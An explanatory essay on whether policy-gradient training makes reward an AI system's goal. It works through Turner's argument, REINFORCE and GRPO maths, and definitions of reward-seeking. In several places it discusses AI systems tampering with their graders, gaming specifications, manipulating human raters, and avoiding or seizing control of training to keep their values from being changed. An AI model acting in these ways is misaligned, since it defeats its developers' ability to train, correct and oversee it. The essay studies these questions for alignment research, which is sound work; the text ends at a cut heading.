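# Does policy-gradient training make reward an AI's goal, or only reinforce the computations that earned it?

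## What it would mean for reward to become a model's goal

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Game-playing programs have learned this way for decades, and developers now apply the method to large language models after they have learned to predict text. Researchers call the score "reward". The word suggests something the system would want, and many people who write about the risks of AI have assumed that a capable enough system would come to want it.

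In 2022 Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting system may have a goal other than reward. Turner's critics answer that a computation aimed at reward would collect the most reward, so training would strengthen that computation most reliably.

### A robot, a bin and a counter

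Suppose a robot's job is to put trash in a bin. At each moment, its computer receives an image of the room and picks an action, such as rolling forward, closing the gripper or letting go. The rule that picks the actions is called the policy. In modern systems, it is a neural network that gives each available action a probability in the current situation. An episode is one complete attempt at the job, such as ten minutes in a littered room. A second camera hangs above the bin, connected to a small program that adds a point whenever an item drops in. The camera and program together are the grader, and the points are the reward. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm changes the numbers inside the network, which makes actions that led to many points more probable.

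Language models fit the same scheme. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a minimal setup with two models: the policy, which is the language model being trained, and a reward model, which scores what the policy writes. The scores may also come from a human rater or from unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right outputs. An episode may be a single answer or several hours of work on a programming problem.

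In this arrangement, the robot could run for a year without ever receiving its score as an input. Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, stressed that in the standard setup the policy picks each action without using the reward, which the algorithm uses only afterwards to change the policy.

### Whose target?

An early reply to Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* objected that the title implies there is only one target. The reply proposed distinguishing the algorithm's target from the policy's target, and dropping the phrase "the agent's target", which could mean either. The people who built the system also have a target, so "the target" could mean any of three things.

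Hardly anyone disputes that the training algorithm optimizes reward. It adjusts the network in whatever direction it estimates will raise the average total reward per episode. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this the base objective in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

The trained policy may not be trying to bring about anything. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap isn't an optimizer because it does no searching itself. The robot's network could similarly be a bundle of habits, such as closing the gripper on crumpled things and turning toward the bin when the gripper is full. If the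 network does search, Hubinger and colleagues call the objective it uses the mesa-objective ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). Mikulik, one of the coauthors, reads the definition more loosely and cares about whether a system is goal-directed, even if it doesn't strictly maximize anything. The looser reading suits language models better, since few people would claim to have found a tidy search procedure inside one.

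The designers want a clean room. The camera and its program are a stand-in for that, and a poor one if the robot can earn points without cleaning. Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" for the problem of matching the base objective to the designers' intention, and "inner alignment" for the problem of matching the policy's own objective to the base objective.

Their vocabulary doesn't distinguish an agent that pursues what the reward function describes from one that pursues the reward itself. In their leading example, a maze, the reward function gives 1 if the agent reached a door and 0 otherwise, and an agent that robustly seeks doors counts as aligned with that function. Such an agent wants doors and may have no interest in the number the function returns. Likewise, a robot that wants trash in the bin pursues what its reward function describes. People who ask whether reward becomes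 the goal are asking about a robot that instead wants the counter to go up.

### Two definitions of the second robot

Under Turner's strict definition, a reward optimizer collects a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task done over the task done without reward. Suppose the robot stands between two rooms. In the left room, the counter is faulty and climbs for as long as the robot stands there. In the right room there is real trash, but someone has unplugged the camera, so picking it up earns no reward. A reward optimizer reliably goes left in cases like this. The definition covers only behavior, so a policy could meet it without any explicit representation of reward inside the network.

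Researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, offer a broader definition. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a model is a reward-seeker to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its actions. This can vary with the setting. A model might rely on rough habits about what pleases users in ordinary chat, yet reason about graders on programming tasks that resemble its training. "Grader" here also includes the scorer in a safety test or a monitor that watches the model during use.

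The broad definition does not specify why the model follows the grader. A terminal reward-seeker treats the grader's approval as an end in itself, while an instrumental one seeks approval to protect something else. For example, a robot that cares about clean floors and has worked out that training changes policies that score badly might seek points to protect that goal. Højmark and colleagues count this robot as a reward-seeker. It probably would not meet Turner's definition, because it should return to cleaning as soon as points stop affecting its future. But in a test run entirely inside training, it could easily be mistaken for a robot that does meet that definition.

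(The strict definition does not quite nest inside the broad one. A policy that drifts toward rising counters out of blind habit could pass Turner's test while representing no grader at all. With language models, which have read about graders at length, this corner case matters less.)

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode. It places this AI in a wider family of "fitness-seekers", which also includes AIs that would want each single action to be strongly reinforced and AIs that would want developers to deploy them regardless of reward.

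### Gaming and tampering

The terms "specification gaming" and "reward tampering" describe what a system does, not why it does it. Much confusion has come from inferring a system's motives from its behavior alone.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines gaming as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The robot games its specification if it repeatedly lifts the same can out of the bin and drops it back in, earning a point each time. The best-known real case is an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues say that the boat is not a reward-seeker. It earned a lot of reward in a way nobody intended, but nothing suggests that it represented a grader. They do count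 gaming as reward-seeking when a model exploits the loophole because it knows that something is scoring it, but they admit that the distinction is blurry because models can be more or less aware of their situation.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, which excludes gaming. The paper distinguishes two kinds. The robot could alter the reward function, for instance by rewriting the program so that the counter always shows its maximum, or it could corrupt the information that reaches the function, by holding a picture of a falling can in front of the camera. As a real example of the first kind, the paper cites rats that could press a button to stimulate the pleasure center of their own brains and soon forgot to eat and sleep. It adds a partly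 real example from software. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score.

Tampering is better evidence of a reward optimizer than gaming is, but it isn't conclusive. A policy could stumble on a sequence of moves that raises the counter, earn many points, and then repeat the sequence with no more insight than the boat had. Nor does the absence of tampering rule out a reward optimizer, because one that has no way to reach the counter will pick up trash to earn points.

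### Why the two look the same in training

So put two robots in the same training run. One aims at trash in the bin, and the other aims at points. As long as the counter goes up exactly when trash goes in, both pick the same actions and both collect the same reward. Nothing in the record of actions and scores separates them. (The algorithm's update does pass through the insides of the network, and whether it treats the two alike is a further question.)

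The same problem arises with goals other than reward. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which every door during training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" describe the same behavior and earn the same score. In Mikulik's version, the researchers freeze the policy and move the agent to mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent may go to the doors, lose its competence and twitch or walk into walls, or skillfully go to the red objects every time. Only the last two outcomes show that anything was wrong, and neither could have appeared during training.

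Training on some mazes with blue doors can correct an agent that pursues redness, because the agent will score badly there and the algorithm will change it. This does not work for an agent that pursues reward. Højmark and colleagues note that a policy that correctly anticipates the grader will score well on any new training task, so the algorithm has nothing to penalize. When the grader makes a mistake during training, a robot whose goal is a clean room loses points, while a robot whose goal is reward does not.

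The difference shows when the grader is wrong or absent. If someone unplugs the camera in a customer's house, the first robot keeps cleaning, while the second no longer has the signal it was tracking and might do anything. If the counter is within reach, the second robot has a reason to tamper with it. The first would have a reason only if it wanted points for some other purpose.

### From "need not" to "will not"

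Before Turner, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued in a short chapter that reinforcement learning systems "are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents". Drexler's reasons came mostly from engineering practice. When DeepMind trained agents to play many Atari games, the scores from different games could not be added up as a single kind of value, and researchers had to keep rescaling them to get a useful training signal. Researchers also give extra rewards along the way to steer an agent toward a goal, but those rewards don't measure the value of reaching it. Modern systems pool experience from many copies of an agent running in parallel, so a given copy does not learn from "its own" reward. These are good reasons to think that reward works as a training signal and that the training system is distinct from the agent it produces. They provide much less evidence about what that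 agent will end up pursuing, and Drexler granted that reward-seeking agents can sometimes serve as useful models.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Utility ≠ Reward* considered the agent's side of the question the same year. Both use evolution as an analogy: natural selection favored humans for reproducing, but humans mostly care about other things, some of which (family, legacy) correlate with reproduction. Mikulik concluded that it would be premature to say a trained agent is optimizing for its reward, which seems right. Mikulik's other argument, that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective because one cannot pursue something one has no direct access to, is too quick. People can work for a reputation after their death because they can represent it, even though they will never have access to it. A network with a concept of its grader could similarly aim at the grader's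 approval. Mikulik partly concedes this by allowing that the policy might hold an accurate representation of the reward.

In July 2022 Turner made a stronger claim than the 2019 paper, which had said that a trained system need not pursue its reward. Turner predicted that such systems in general will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and added that reward should not be read as a statement of what is good, because its role is to reinforce computations. The evolutionary analogy can support the 2019 claim, since a single counterexample is enough to show that a trained system need not pursue its reward. Turner's prediction also requires an account of what training does to a network, and most of the argument since then has been about that account.

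Turner later added a note to the essay limiting its claim to model-free policy-gradient training. Policy-gradient methods raise or lower the probability of sampled actions according to the reward that followed. "Model-free" means that the system does not plan by running a model of its environment to find the actions that would bring the most reward. Turner expected to reach similar conclusions about model-based methods, but had analyzed them less. Turner did not expect reward optimization even from a program that searches ahead through possible moves and uses a neural network to rate the resulting positions, but made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by design. Turner guessed that the key factor is how much of a system's computation goes into search when it acts. Everitt and colleagues use "RL agent" for any agent that optimizes a reward signal, so their analysis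 of when such agents have reason to tamper assumes that reward is already the goal. PPO and GRPO, two policy-gradient methods commonly used on language models, do not include a planner that searches for reward, so if a model trained with them pursues reward, that pursuit must have formed inside the network.

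## What a policy-gradient update does to the network

Policy-gradient training changes a network only by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. If a model ends up pursuing reward, it does so because of a long series of weight changes. The simplest rule for making those changes is REINFORCE. Williams (1992) set it out in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and proved what it does on average.

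### From expected reward to a weight change

Write θ for all the network's weights together, and τ for the full record of one episode: the first situation, the action the policy took, the situation that followed, and so on to the end. R(τ) is the total reward for that episode, and p(τ) is the probability that the current policy produces it. The training algorithm tries to raise the expected reward J, which is the average of R(τ) over all possible episodes, weighted by how probable each one is:

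J(θ) = Σ p(τ) · R(τ) = E[ R(τ) ]

The E stands for an average over the episodes that the current policy produces. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is a list with one entry per weight, showing how fast J would rise if that weight increased slightly. A small step along the gradient raises J more than an equally small step in any other direction.

When the weights change, p(τ) changes, because the policy becomes more or less likely to behave in that way. R(τ) does not change, since the grader gives the same record the same score whatever the weights are. This gives

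∇J = Σ R(τ) · ∇p(τ)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it runs over every possible episode. Nor can anyone estimate it by letting the policy run for a while and averaging, because the terms are no longer weighted by p(τ). A fact from calculus solves the problem. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so ∇p(τ) equals p(τ) · ∇log p(τ). Putting that in restores the weighting:

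∇J = Σ p(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log p(τ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇log p(τ) ]

The last step simplifies log p(τ). The probability of an episode is a long product: the chance of the starting situation, times the policy's probability for each action it took, times the chance that the world responded to each action as it did. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The network's weights have no influence on how a can falls, so every term that describes the world has a gradient of zero and drops out. With π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, what remains is

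∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σ ∇log π(a|s) ]

where the sum runs over the actions in the episode. REINFORCE runs some episodes, computes R(τ) · Σ ∇log π(a|s) for each, averages the results, multiplies by a small constant called the learning rate, and adds the outcome to the weights.

The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of weight change that makes the action just taken more probable in the same situation. A positive reward moves the weights that way, a negative reward moves them the opposite way, and a larger reward moves them further.

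*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the derivation applies unchanged to language models. The action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The grader usually gives one score for the whole answer. Plain REINFORCE then applies that score to every token, so a comma in a proof gets the same score as the decisive step.

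### Reward as a multiplier

In the formula, reward is a single number that multiplies something else. Williams calls the other factor the "characteristic eligibility" and points out that the network can add it up while the episode is still running, because it depends only on the network's own operation. At the end of the episode, then, the direction of the change is already settled up to its sign. The reward determines whether to go forward or backward along it, and how far. (When the algorithm averages over a batch, the rewards also determine which episodes count most.)

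The formula includes the reward's value but not its source. If the camera above the robot's bin fails and a technician who is watching types in the points it would have reported, the weights change in exactly the same way. The same is true if a bug or a random number generator happens to produce those numbers. The algorithm can also work without any information about how the grader works, because the derivation never takes the grader's derivative.

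As Mikulik stressed, the network does not receive the reward as an input either. *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a post from December 2022, concludes from this that a trained model's goal obviously won't be to get more reward. This inference has the same flaw as Mikulik's argument about access, because a language model given the text "your code must pass these tests" can predict its score without ever receiving it. The network can have a concept of reward even though the update rule does not give it one.

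PPO multiplies each sampled action's update by an "advantage", which measures how much better things went than a second network predicted. It also removes the incentive to push an action's probability further once it has moved a set distance in the favored direction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. In both methods, the grader's score reaches the policy only as part of a number that scales the updates to the probabilities of sampled actions.

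### A policy with three features

A very small policy shows what such a push does. Suppose the robot has one decision to make, whether to close its gripper, and the network bases it on three features, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). The first is "trash ahead", the second is "wall is blue" and the third is "this will be rewarded". Each feature has a weight, and the network adds up the weights of the features that are on:

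z = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

It then closes the gripper with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This function, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability, and zero into 0.50.

For this policy, when the robot acts, the gradient of the log-probability comes to (1 − p) for each weight whose feature is on, and zero for each weight whose feature is off. The change to a weight is therefore

learning rate × reward × (1 − p) × feature

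Williams derives the same rule for this kind of unit. When the robot does not act, −p replaces (1 − p).

All the weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 1. There is trash ahead, the wall is blue, and the robot happens to close its gripper. The table shows the result of one update for different rewards, first with the third feature off and then with it on.

| "This will be rewarded" | Reward | Change to w₁ and w₂ | Change to w₃ | Probability of acting afterwards |
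|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| off | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.73 |
| off | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| on | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.82 |

The blue wall didn't help earn the point, but the single update raised its weight as much as the trash weight because both features were present. In a blue room with no trash, the robot would now close its gripper with probability 0.62. Further episodes in rooms of other colors would make the trash weight larger than the blue-wall weight.

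When the third feature is off, its weight stays at zero however large the reward is. Turner's side of the argument depends on the fact that a reward creates no tendency to act on predictions of reward if no such prediction was active when the robot acted. The critics can point to the last row, where the prediction is active and its weight rises exactly as much as the others. Unlike trash or blue walls, the prediction might also be on in every task that earns a reward. The arithmetic doesn't support either side over the other, because it depends only on whether each feature is on or off, not on what the feature represents.

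The example also shows why it is misleading to treat a reward of 1 as the action's value. Suppose the robot keeps meeting the same scene, with the third feature off, and earns 1 each time it acts. Three updates raise the probability of acting from 0.50 to 0.73, then 0.82, then 0.87, and further updates keep pushing it toward 1. A reward of 2 would push it there faster. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a 2023 post, observes that under many policy-gradient methods, one kind of rewarded event, such as writing words related to weddings, can produce any number of updates. The post proposes a modified advantage under which a fixed reward moves the policy only a fixed amount from its starting point. In the post's tests on neural networks, the policy no longer collapsed onto one output, though it was unclear whether it would settle at all.

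### The average of many updates

On average, the update follows the slope of expected reward, even though a single update looks like a crude kind of habit formation. Suppose that in the scene with trash and a blue wall (third feature off, all weights at zero), closing the gripper earns a reward of 1 and doing nothing earns 0. Expected reward is then p, the probability of closing the gripper. The robot closes the gripper half the time, which raises the trash weight by 0.5, and otherwise earns nothing and leaves the weight unchanged. The average change is 0.25, which equals the slope of expected reward with respect to that weight, p(1 − p).

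Williams proved that, when all weights share one learning rate, the average REINFORCE update equals the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward. A second theorem extends this to episodes with many steps and a single reward at the end. Each sampled update only makes recent actions more or less likely, regardless of what the policy is aiming at, but the average update points in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Critics of Turner start from this result. If a small increase in a weight would raise expected reward, the average update increases that weight, whatever kind of computation it belongs to.

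This is consistent with the third weight staying at zero. If "this will be rewarded" is off in every training episode, changing its weight would not change the reward the policy collects, so its entry in the gradient is zero. The theorem is about reward in the episodes the current policy produces, so it gives no information about what the robot would do in a customer's house with the camera unplugged.

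*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes the standard point that the gradient estimate is correct on average over batches that the current policy collects, but the estimate from any one batch can differ from the true gradient. The difference can be large. Suppose acting earns a reward of 2 and doing nothing earns a reward of 1. If the robot happens to do nothing, the reward of 1 makes doing nothing more likely, and the probability of acting falls from 0.50 to 0.27, although acting is the better choice. On average, the trash weight still rises by 0.25 because acting earns the larger reward.

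Such accidents can be permanent. Williams notes that a simple REINFORCE-type rule with two actions always settles on one of them, and has some chance of settling on the worse one, even though its updates on average always move toward the better one. In 2026 the AI safety group Geodesic simulated many training runs on a choice between three actions, two of which gave equal reward and started out equally likely. Individual runs ended with quite different mixtures of the two, depending on which action the policy happened to sample early, and the mixtures varied more across runs with small batches and large steps.

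The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward. In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, a baseline of 1.5 gives acting a multiplier of 0.5 and doing nothing a multiplier of −0.5. Whichever the robot does, the trash weight then goes up by 0.25, so every sample moves the policy the right way. The baseline doesn't change the average update, because it shifts every action's multiplier by the same amount. The action probabilities must add up to one, so the effects of an equal shift cancel on average. For the same reason, an algorithm can ignore rewards that arrived before an action when it adjusts that action's probability.

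With a baseline, even a reward of 0 can change the policy. GRPO subtracts a baseline, the group's average reward, from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four answers to a programming problem, and only one passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the multipliers are about 1.73 for the answer that passed and −0.58 for each of the others. Shen and colleagues note that GRPO applies an answer's multiplier equally to all of its tokens. If all four answers had passed, each reward of 1 would have equaled the average and had no effect on the policy.

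Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the algorithm's objective. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) analyzes the case where every answer is either right or wrong. REINFORCE's objective is then the probability p of a right answer, averaged over the questions, and GRPO's is close to the average of arcsin(√p). Both rise with p, so the two methods push the model in the same direction on any single question. But under GRPO, a small gain on a question that the model solves 1% of the time counts about five times as much as an equal gain on one it solves half the time. The claim that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward is therefore exact for REINFORCE and somewhat approximate for the methods that developers use on language models, and the difference doesn't obviously favor either side of the debate.

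### Does the update reinforce computations?

Turner summarizes this by saying that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. The formula contains weights and action probabilities but no term for computations, so the claim that an update strengthened a computation is an interpretation of many small weight changes. That interpretation can be wrong even in the three-feature policy, where each weight belongs to exactly one feature.

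All the weights in that example began at zero, so when the robot first closed its gripper, neither the trash nor the wall influenced what it did, and both actions were equally likely. The update created a trash-grabbing computation, since there was none to strengthen.

After a rewarded action, the update moves each active feature toward supporting that action, which weakens any active feature that opposed it. Suppose that the trash weight has reached 1 and the blue-wall weight is −1, so that a blue wall counts against acting. The two cancel, and the robot happens to act and earns a reward of 1. The trash weight then rises to 1.5 and the blue-wall weight to −0.5. The blue-wall computation was active throughout a rewarded episode, but the update halved its influence.

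Turner corrected *Reward is not the optimization target* in November 2022, four months after publishing it. The original text said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner wrote that this "is not true in general" and changed the text to say that training uses reward to make certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The corrected essay also calls reward "the creator of new lines of cognition entirely" and gives the example of a person who, after enough pizza, acquires the new thought that one shouldn't buy pizza when mostly full.

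Part of the original idea survives. According to a footnote in the essay, the claim that reward reinforces existing thoughts is really a claim about how updates depend on the existing weights. In a slightly deeper network, for example, the "trash ahead" feature could be the output of an earlier layer that has its own weights for detecting trash in the camera image, and that output could vary in strength. Williams showed that REINFORCE can update those earlier weights too when combined with backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight in a layered network affects the output. Their update is proportional to w₁, the weight that connects the detector to the action, so the detector does not change while w₁ is zero. After the first reward has raised w₁ to 0.5, the next reward also adjusts the detector so that it responds more strongly to what the camera just saw. An update therefore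 changes a computation more if that computation already affects the action, which is close to what most people would mean by reinforcement.

For a related reason, Turner expects updates to follow a network's existing concepts. Someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general. The neural tangent kernel measures this kind of generalization by how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In the three-feature policy, the kernel is the number of active features two situations share. A blue room without trash shares one feature with the original scene, so the first reward raised z there by 0.5, half as much as in the original scene.

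Policy-gradient updates can build new computations as well as strengthen existing ones, so a network that starts with nothing aimed at reward could still acquire a computation that is. Turner's prediction would be nearly certain for such a network if updates could only strengthen what was already there, but they can do more than that. Still, a critic cannot assume that training will build a reward-seeking circuit just because the finished circuit would score well. The gradient measures the effect of small changes to the current weights. If a circuit needs many weights to change together, and none of the early changes would raise expected reward, the average update does not push toward it.

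## The case that reward does not become the goal

Turner expects that training usually won't build a reward-seeking circuit, mostly because a network already has other goals by the time it learns what reward is. For example, a network trained to deal with trash learns to do so before it knows about reward.

### The argument in steps

In the main example of *Reward is not the optimization target*, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press triggers an update. Turner calls the reward a "cognition-updater" here, because he thinks the ordinary word leads people to assume that a learner would want it. Laid out in order, his argument goes like this:

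1. Reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and each update depends on what the network already computes.
2. Early in training, an AI that is putting trash away is "thinking about" the world in front of it, not about the cognition-updater.
3. The updates therefore build computations that recognize trash, seek it and put it away.
4. The most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to make decisions for the sake of reward already, and then have updates generalize them. This AI has made no such decisions.
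5. When the AI later works out what the button does, it judges the button by the goals it has by then, and pressing the button puts no trash away.
6. The AI can also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into an AI that presses buttons and neglects trash. Its own goals give it a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, though he expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker interest in it. He also grants that ordinary English may poorly describe what a gradient update does inside a network.

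### Why trash would come first

The claim about updates follows from the mathematics, but the claim that an early network attends to trash and not to reward is a guess about what networks represent. Turner supports the guess by comparing reward to the color of a wall. Someone might ask why an early agent wouldn't think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then grab it". Turner asks in return why an agent in a blue room wouldn't think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then grab it", and why anyone would consider either possibility.

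This is a fair answer for a network that starts from random weights, because such a network has no concept of reward. But a network that has the concept and predicts its surroundings accurately would think that putting trash away leads to reward, and not that it turns walls blue, because only the first is true.

Turner gave another reason in the comments below the essay. When one computation already produces the rewarded action, training strengthens a later one very little, an effect known as gradient starvation. Suppose the robot in the three-feature policy has learned a trash weight of about 4.6, so that it grabs trash with probability 0.99, before the feature "this will be rewarded" first switches on. When the robot then grabs some trash and earns a reward of 1, the feature's weight rises by 1 − 0.99, or 0.01. In an untrained robot it would have risen by 0.5, an increase that now takes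 more than eighty rewarded grabs. Under GRPO the late feature may gain nothing, since a group of answers that all succeed produces no update.

So if the robot learns to respond to trash first and becomes good at its job, training pushes it very little toward caring about reward. But this only holds where the trash habit already earns the points. Suppose there is no trash in view, and closing the gripper still earns a point because the gripper's shadow produces a false camera reading. The trash feature is off, so the robot closes its gripper only half the time, and the first rewarded attempt raises the weight on "this will be rewarded" by the full 0.5. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano based his main reply to Turner on the fact that real graders make errors.

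Steven Byrnes, who models the human brain as a reinforcement learner and agrees with much of Turner's view, was more cautious than Turner about the start of training. In the first few rewarded examples, the task and the reward occur together, so the agent might come to want the task, the reward or both, and Byrnes thought it was generally hard to predict which. I don't think anyone could claim more than that from the mathematics.

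### Leaving the button alone

Suppose the robot acquires goals about trash and later learns how its counter works. Turner is right that this knowledge alone gives it no reason to raise the counter. Similarly, learning that a drug would make a person want more of it does not by itself give that person a reason to take it.

Turner also claims that the robot would actively avoid the counter, and he developed this claim with a different example in his reply to Christiano. An agent that has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. The agent understands its own training well enough to foresee that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries, so it never enters the maze.

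The update rule allows this because policy-gradient updates use only the episodes that the policy produces, so a reward the agent never collects can't change the policy. But the agent has to avoid the maze almost perfectly. If it enters 1% of the time, the average push toward entering is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100, or about 1. That is four times the average push that first taught the robot to grab trash. In the simple policy, with a learning rate of 1, a single visit would add 99 to z and make the agent almost certain to enter the maze. PPO would limit the size of that update, but later visits would keep pushing the policy toward entering.

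The commenter Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict the effects of its updates could also predict the larger reward, and that any sensible planning agent would then go for the blueberry. This assumes that the agent wants the reward it predicts, which is the point in dispute. Turner replied that long before people knew the brain had reward circuitry, they noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it, so an agent could avoid a change in its values without giving reward much weight.

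In another story from the comments, which Turner edited and approved, an agent earns a reward of 1 whenever a person approves of what it did. Partway through training, the updates have made it honest and nice. It then realizes that tricking the person would also earn approval, but it avoids tricks so that training won't turn it into something that wants approval by any means. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, doubted this. He argued that training in a complicated environment should also reinforce a habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, which would lead the agent toward subtle manipulation. Turner answered that the habit would probably narrow to trying new things that don't obviously threaten the agent's current values, but said he was not very confident of this.

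For this to happen, the agent needs stable goals, an accurate picture of its own training and tight control over what it tries, all before training has changed its goals. The mathematics doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. Even an agent that met them might not leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the AI would probably want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change its values. Pope classed this as power-seeking, not reward-seeking, but the trainer would lose control of the button in either case.

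### Selection for everything that came with reward

A common objection to Turner is that training selects agents for high reward and so should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that selecting for something does not in general produce an agent that optimizes for it, and uses the same evolution analogy as the 2019 papers. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well organisms and their relatives pass on the genes they share, but it did not produce organisms that try to maximize that fitness.

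The counterexample doesn't show how often the inference fails, or whether it fails for reinforcement learning. The two cases also differ in an important way, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness for nearly all of human evolution, so there were no thoughts about fitness for selection to favor. Training can reinforce thoughts about reward if the network already has that concept.

Byrnes thought the relevant comparison was learning within a lifetime, where the brain's rewards involve things like hunger, sex and friendship. The evidence from that comparison is mixed. Turner thinks people usually don't wirehead, or stimulate their own reward systems directly, because they have come to care about other things, such as their dogs. But in a footnote he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. That choice is very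 close to the one in his own definition of a reward optimizer, although he doesn't assume that pleasure is the brain's training signal.

Turner's other reply, which does not depend on evolution, is that selection for reward is equally strong selection for whatever always accompanies reward, as in the maze with red doors. This selection gives reward optimizers no advantage over agents that simply reach goals quickly or pick up a lot of trash.

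This step has the firmest mathematical support of any in Turner's case. As long as reward and its correlates always occur together, a policy that pursues reward and one that pursues a correlate can behave alike, and so have the same expected reward, J. Even then, training may be more likely to produce one than the other, because updates also depend on how a policy computes its actions.

Turner argues that the theorems guaranteeing an algorithm will find the policy that earns the most reward don't apply to real AI training. His example is value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes value backward from rewarding situations to the ones that lead to them. If cocaine on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, its value eventually reaches the agent's living room and the agent sets off to get it. The theorems require the agent to try every action,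 but a real AI that tried each one even once would soon destroy itself, so no sensible training process meets their conditions. Turner is right about that, but it only removes one argument for reward optimization. An agent doesn't have to try anything dangerous to start pursuing reward, because it earns reward whenever it succeeds at ordinary work.

### Whether the point was new

A 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues distinguished the base objective from the mesa-objective. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author, commented on Turner's essay that its basic conceptual point was already in that paper. Hubinger agreed, and added that by 2022 most serious alignment researchers understood the distinction. It was already in circulation in February 2021, when the podcast AXRP introduced an interview with Hubinger as a discussion of how a learned model's goals could differ from the goals used to select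 it.

Turner replied that the 2019 paper still calls reward an "objective" and is mostly about which policies training would select, not how individual updates change a network. Van Merwijk considered the label a matter of terminology. The paper's account of deception, in which a model understands the training process and behaves so that training reinforces it, would make sense only to a reader who already thought of training as reinforcing existing computations. Turner later reread Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward*, was pleasantly surprised, and concluded that at least some people had understood the point earlier than he had thought. He also reported that a senior researcher had recently made exactly the mistake the essay describes, and had acknowledged it.

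This dispute is mostly about who deserves credit. Neither van Merwijk nor Hubinger said that reward becomes the goal, and van Merwijk was surprised that people who had read the 2019 paper still believed in certain wireheading scenarios. Turner went beyond the paper by predicting that reward would not become the goal.

### Which algorithms the argument covers

The writer gwern disputes Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target, arguing that it is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Their disagreement prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. One answer contends that Turner's claim fails even for the model-free policy-gradient methods Turner had limited it to, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that itself learns to plan for reward.

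The answer's example is a choice between two levers, where the left one gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives nothing. A simple network trained with REINFORCE and given no input learns to pull the left lever. If the rewards are swapped after training stops, it keeps pulling left, and it unlearns the habit only slowly when training resumes. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, can be trained the same way on levers that sometimes swap, with its reward history as input. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then abruptly switches, even though its weights are frozen. It has learned to estimate the chance that a swap has happened and to pull the lever more likely to give the reward.

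This means we can't conclude that the trained network doesn't plan for reward just because the training algorithm doesn't. The same answer gives the example of evolution, which doesn't plan but produced people who plan how to win at Go. So Turner's analogy can also be used to argue for the opposite conclusion.

The lever-pulling network falls short of being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. It has no task apart from collecting reward, so the two can't be separated to test which it pursues. Unlike the trash robot, it also receives its rewards as input. Language models fall between the two. The grader's score usually doesn't appear in the text they read, but a model that runs unit tests and sees the results is in much the same position as the lever-pulling network.

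### How strongly to put it

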